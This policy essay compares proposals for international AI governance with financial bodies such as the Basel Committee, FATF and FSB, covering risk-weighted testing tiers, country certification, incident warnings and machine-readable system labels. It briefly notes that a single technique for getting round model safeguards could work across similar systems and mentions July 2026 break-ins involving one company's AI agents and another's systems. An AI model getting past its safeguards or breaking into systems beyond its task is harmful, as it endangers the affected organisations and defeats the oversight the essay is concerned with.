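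Some developers want uniform rules. Six signed the voluntary White House accord, and according to Reuters, OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules. Companies also lobbied for common standards in derivatives. But companies that ask for a uniform rule usually want a particular one. Lancieri and colleagues fear that companies could harmonise rules by persuading every government to adopt light ones. New York's law lost its audit requirement as it became more like California's, so convergence can weaken a rule even when no company relocates.

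There is also less existing law to change for AI than there was for finance. American accounting standards were hard to replace because loan contracts and the tax code depended on them. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. While that share stays low, the difficulty of fitting a foreign rule to domestic law, k in the earlier formula, should be lower.

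This advantage may not last. Johannes Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital rules, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. They find that governments agree on principles but differ in how they implement them. Governments are also giving AI duties to existing institutions. Four fifths of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so a privacy or cybersecurity regulator may handle AI incident reports using its own forms and deadlines. The longer these arrangements last, the harder they will be to change.

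### Is harmonisation premature?

Some people would rather keep national rules different for now. The economist Lawrence J. White describes one such argument about finance: many national rules stop markets from working well, so harmonising them would preserve their faults, while competition between countries could remove them. The argument is stronger for AI, because nobody has yet shown which tests reliably predict serious harm, and a country that tries a different test might find a better one.

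Competition between rules works best when those who choose a weak rule also suffer the losses it causes. An investor who buys shares on a badly regulated exchange may lose money and go elsewhere next time. If a country lets a developer release a dangerous model without testing it, many of the victims could live in other countries, and their losses won't lead that developer's customers to avoid it. The case for waiting is therefore strong for published frameworks, where mistakes do little harm, and weaker for testing and the security of model weights.

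Another objection is that AI may not need its own international rules. Hacking, fraud and unsafe products are already illegal in most countries, whatever the technology. Schwab and colleagues discuss a related argument by Anton Leicht, who thinks that countries without frontier developers have little chance of constraining those elsewhere and should concentrate on how people and companies use AI at home. Existing regulators probably are better placed than a new AI body to oversee a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications. But laws on use generally apply after someone has misused a model or caused harm. They do little to stop the theft of model weights, and a country that regulates only use has to accept whatever dangerous abilities foreign developers have built into their models.

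Much of the disagreement is about what governments would harmonise. A detailed standard for testing models could be out of date before most countries had adopted it, and might commit them all to the same mistake. A common definition of a serious incident is much less risky. Regulators could still require different safeguards, and they could compare incident reports to learn whose safeguards worked.

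## Would an AI body modelled on the financial ones work?

Several proposals would model an AI institution on the Basel Committee, the FATF or the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Others would start with technical standards and leave common laws for later.

### A Basel Committee for AI

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and head of the Bank of Spain, called for a coordinated global response to AI, but he did not set out a design for an institution. He thought other fields could draw "to a certain extent" on the way financial regulators cooperate, according to *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024).

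An AI committee modelled on the financial ones would need officials who already supervise AI developers and broadly agree on what they want to prevent. The central bankers behind Basel I knew what a banking crisis looked like, and most banks also wanted to avoid failing. AI officials disagree more about which disaster to fear, and some of the people they worry about are trying to cause harm.

The usual answer is that officials could start with voluntary standards, which would let them get to know one another and build up staff before attempting anything stricter. Basel I was crude too, and the Committee improved it later. But this depends on having time to improve the standards after the first serious accident.

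Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July 2026, is much more specific. Mehta argues that current AI rules apply to one model or one release at a time, while a weakness could build up at several developers at once. For example, the same trick for getting round a model's safeguards might work on every system with a similar design. Mehta's plan adapts six parts of Basel III and covers models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable.

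| In Basel III | Counterpart for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and independent audits for riskier deployments | No full counterpart |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | A top tier for developers whose failure would spread | The EU's category of systemic-risk models |
| Extra capital when lending surges | Extra safeguards when capabilities surge | Nothing |
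| Public disclosure | Published compute use, test results and incident counts | Some EU duties and company reports |
| Plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | Pause commitments in some earlier company policies |
| Central banks' technical staff | Government experts who can check developers' claims | Testing bodies in Britain, the United States and the EU |

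To decide which deployments are riskier, Mehta multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how independently the model can act, and the second measures how many users and other systems it can affect. In his worked example, a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives a result of about 3.2 × 10²⁵.

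But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the agent's true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. With those figures, the regulator gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. Fuller disclosure might have kept the agent out of that tier.

Testing also counts for more when the testers are independent and can see inside the model. The developer's own staff tested the agent for 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Another 400 hours from a contractor count as 196, and 80 hours from a government institute with limited access count as 32. The total is 588 against a required 1,000. The agent also falls short on a measure of how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, so the developer can't give it more users or tools, and the agent can no longer change software that feeds into the company's products until an independent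 audit.

### Requirements that rise with capabilities

Under Basel III, regulators can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when lending grows unusually fast (third row of the table). In the Basel Committee's guide, the requirement starts when the ratio of credit to GDP is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend and reaches its maximum at 10 points. At 6 points, halfway between, it would be 1.25 percent.

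Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap is the index of capability growth mentioned earlier, which he calls the Capability Surge Index. Its main input is growth in the combined risk figures of all top-tier developers, calculated as above. It also includes the danger tests and benchmark scores so that it reacts faster. Regulators would measure all this over weeks or a few quarters, because AI changes faster than lending.

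Suppose the index normally grows by 10 percent a quarter and then jumps by 40 percent. The national regulator might raise the testing requirement from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,500, and lower it again when growth slowed. It could also tighten controls immediately after a single alarming test result, without waiting for the index.

The main input is flawed because both scores are relative to the most advanced system in the industry. Suppose three developers have equally autonomous models, each with a risk figure of 100, for a total of 300. One developer then doubles its model's autonomy while compute and reach stay the same. That model becomes the new benchmark and still scores 1, but the other two drop to 0.5, so the total falls to 200. The index's main input would fall by a third during the kind of surge it should detect. The other inputs might detect it, and a fixed scale for autonomy would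 avoid the problem.

The analogy with bank capital also fails in a crisis. When losses arrive, regulators can release the extra capital so that banks can absorb them and keep lending. After an AI accident, regulators would want stricter controls, and the hours of testing already done could not be used to cover the damage. A testing requirement would therefore serve more to limit risk beforehand than to absorb losses afterwards.

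Mehta acknowledges several other differences. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way they can audit a balance sheet, and no creditors demand higher interest from a careless developer. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend during a panic. A critic could say the ratios would look rigorous without making anyone safer. Mehta replies that regulators should treat the figures as rough estimates and test them in pilot exercises. That is a good case for a pilot in one country, but it also means the figures are not ready to serve as an international standard.

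Countries would link their national systems through a common reporting format and mutual recognition. Mehta thinks that a shared minimum in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to deter regulatory arbitrage. But if the third is not China, the arrangement would leave out many leading developers. China would also have particular reason to distrust the American version, in which reports on dangerous capabilities go to the agency that runs export controls. A government could also use such reports to spy on its own developers or punish those it dislikes. Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials use the data, court review, and an expiry date so that the system lapses unless legislators renew it.

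### A certifier of countries

The FATF rates countries instead of companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would likewise certify countries whose oversight of AI met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

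*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar organisation that would write standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. In the lightest form of monitoring, countries would report on themselves. A stricter form would follow the FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which examine national rules and sometimes their enforcement. The strictest would send inspectors to large data centres, roughly as nuclear inspectors visit reactors.

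The best precedent offered for the trade penalty comes from aviation, where countries can close their airspace to flights from places that fail ICAO's standards. Officials can enforce this rule at the airport because aeroplanes have to land somewhere. But a customs officer looking at a car part cannot tell whether its maker designed it with an uncertified model, and a chatbot's answer does not pass through customs.

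Trager's plan therefore needs someone to enforce its listings, as banks do for the FATF. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to developers in listed countries, but banks act on a listing because they fear their own regulators, and cloud companies would need a similar reason.

Businesses that buy AI could also put pressure on developers, and banks may be the most promising of them. Bank supervisors already expect banks to manage the risks of relying on outside technology companies. If supervisors treated a model from an uncertified country as riskier, a bank might ask the developer for more documents or choose another supplier. As with correspondent banks, no government would have to order a boycott. But there would be little pressure on a developer that sells mostly to consumers or to its own government.

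The harder problem is which countries the organisation would list. The FATF's grey list consists mostly of countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. For frontier AI, the most important ratings would be those of the United States and China. Suppose a country's businesses gain $20 billion a year from American models, and banning those models would reduce its expected accident losses by $2 billion. That country will not impose a ban to enforce a listing of the United States, however bad the rating.

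A certifier could still help to prevent new havens. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Many more countries could then host developers with dangerous models, and most of them would be easier to pressure than the United States or China. Inspections would also become less effective as costs fell, because developers could train models as capable as earlier frontier ones in data centres too small for inspectors to notice.

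Rewards might work better than penalties for some countries. Ho and colleagues suggest reserving access to advanced models or computing power for countries that take part. They also note that many countries follow FATF standards because they find them useful. But Ho and colleagues are unsure who should join at the start. A small group of allies could decide faster, but might struggle to bring in other countries later, especially if those countries had no say in the original standard.

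### A stability board for technology

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, takes the FSB as one of its models. It proposes a "Geotechnology Stability Board", in which officials from many countries would look for dangers that could spread across borders and coordinate the response. The board would also deal directly with the large technology companies, much as financial authorities pay special attention to the largest banks.

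Such a board would suit a problem like the break-ins of July 2026, which involved one company's agents and another's systems. A government that learned of the break-ins could warn the others within hours, and they could check whether similar agents were running in their own countries.

The main difficulty is that the FSB coordinates authorities that already have power. When it identifies a weakness in banks, national supervisors can order the banks to fix it, and the Basel Committee can change the standard. Most countries have no AI authority that could order a developer to withdraw a model, so an AI board would often coordinate only advice. Its defenders could answer that a warning is useful even if only two or three governments can act on it, particularly if those are the countries where frontier developers are based.

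OpenAI has since backed something broader. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from May, describes a formal body led by the United States with China as a member. American leadership would make Washington more likely to accept the plan, but Beijing less likely. The FSB, by contrast, decides by consensus and has had chairs from several countries.

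In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), called on governments to support the safe release of frontier AI models as a priority, according to an FSB announcement. His most immediate concern was that these models would make cyberattacks more dangerous. The FSB was considering what it could do within its mandate, which is limited to financial stability. It could tell banks to prepare for such attacks, but it has no authority over the companies that train the models.

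In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in its other AI project, published twelve draft practices for financial firms that use AI, covering the firms' management, data and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB said it did not intend them as an international standard and had not written them to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, so the project is not an early version of the board that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted.

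Still, the project shows how quickly an existing body can write guidance. The FSB published the final version on 15 October, four months after the draft. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB also dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. Non-binding guidance is easy to correct, which is useful when the technology changes this fast.

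### Common formats before common laws

Another approach is to standardise how companies describe their AI systems while leaving each country free to decide what it will allow. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system across borders, like a nutrition label. It would record who made the system, what it is for, where its training data came from, how much energy it uses and how it performs on measures of bias.

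Their example is a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first. Its file includes a score of 0.87 on one measure of whether different groups receive similar results, and a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. If one country required a score of at least 0.80 and another at least 0.90, their regulators could read the same file and reach opposite decisions. The company would need to prepare the evidence only once, even though the two laws differed.

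Wasi and colleagues are encouraged by the software bill of materials, a standard list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty, after an American executive order and government purchasing rules required it. A government could do the same for AI by refusing to buy systems that lacked the file.

Critics often object that any standard will be out of date by the time companies adopt it. Wasi and colleagues propose revising a stable core every few years and updating specialised additions more often. Critics also fear that the paperwork would favour large companies. Supporters reply that small companies already suffer more from having to satisfy several incompatible sets of rules. That is convincing for small companies that export, but those that sell only at home would just have more paperwork.

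False information is a more serious problem. A digital signature can prove that nobody changed the score of 0.87 after the company signed the file, but not that the company ran a fair test. Signing the result of an unfair test is a new form of paper compliance. Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data, which again depends on having enough qualified inspectors.

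The proposed file is also better suited to everyday AI than to frontier models. Its three core measures are bias, energy use and data origin. It can also record known security weaknesses, but an accurate bias score does not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds considerable uncertainty about what to standardise in advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible.

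Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would leave most of the work to private bodies that are open to many groups and write voluntary standards by consensus. They call this "second-best" because they think practical constraints rule out ideal governance. The closest financial precedent is the IASB, whose standards spread widely once the EU adopted them. Private experts may be able to write a good AI standard, but reluctant developers probably won't adopt it unless a large government or buyer backs it.

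### Who could join, and what if they left?

The table compares the four designs. No AI body like these exists yet, so the entries are inferences from the proposals and from the financial bodies they copy.

| Model | Could the United States and China both join? | Speed | Power to inspect | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Yes, if they agree on the danger | Years for a first standard | Reviews national rules; national regulators examine developers | No penalty; some loss of reputation |
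| FATF | Yes, but neither would accept a bad rating easily | Years to write standards, months to list a country | Examines countries; perhaps data centres later | The body can still rate it and list it |
| FSB | Yes, and this may be the easiest | Hours for a warning, months for guidance | None of its own | It loses the warnings, and others lose its information |
| Technical standards body | Yes, through national bodies and companies | Months or years, then regular updates | Independent auditors check companies | Little; its companies can keep using the format |

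China and the United States both belong to the Basel Committee, the FATF and the FSB, so their rivalry does not rule out shared membership. The information they would have to share matters more. Bank supervisors can discuss capital ratios without revealing anything of military value, but a detailed test of a frontier model might show a rival how to build a better cyberweapon. That favours bodies that exchange warnings or formats over those that inspect data centres. Ho and colleagues raise the same difficulty with inspections, and suggest that automated monitoring might one day check a training run without exposing its secrets.

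Only a body modelled on the FATF could keep up the pressure on a country that left, because the FATF also rates and lists non-members. That pressure would be weakest against a country whose AI models everyone else wants to use. The United States could also influence a Basel-style committee just by threatening to leave, as Bowman came close to doing over bank capital, and the other members might accept a weaker standard to keep it. Reserving AI models and computing power for participants, as Ho and colleagues suggest, would give most countries more to lose by leaving. But the United States would lose very little, since its companies own most of those models and computing power.
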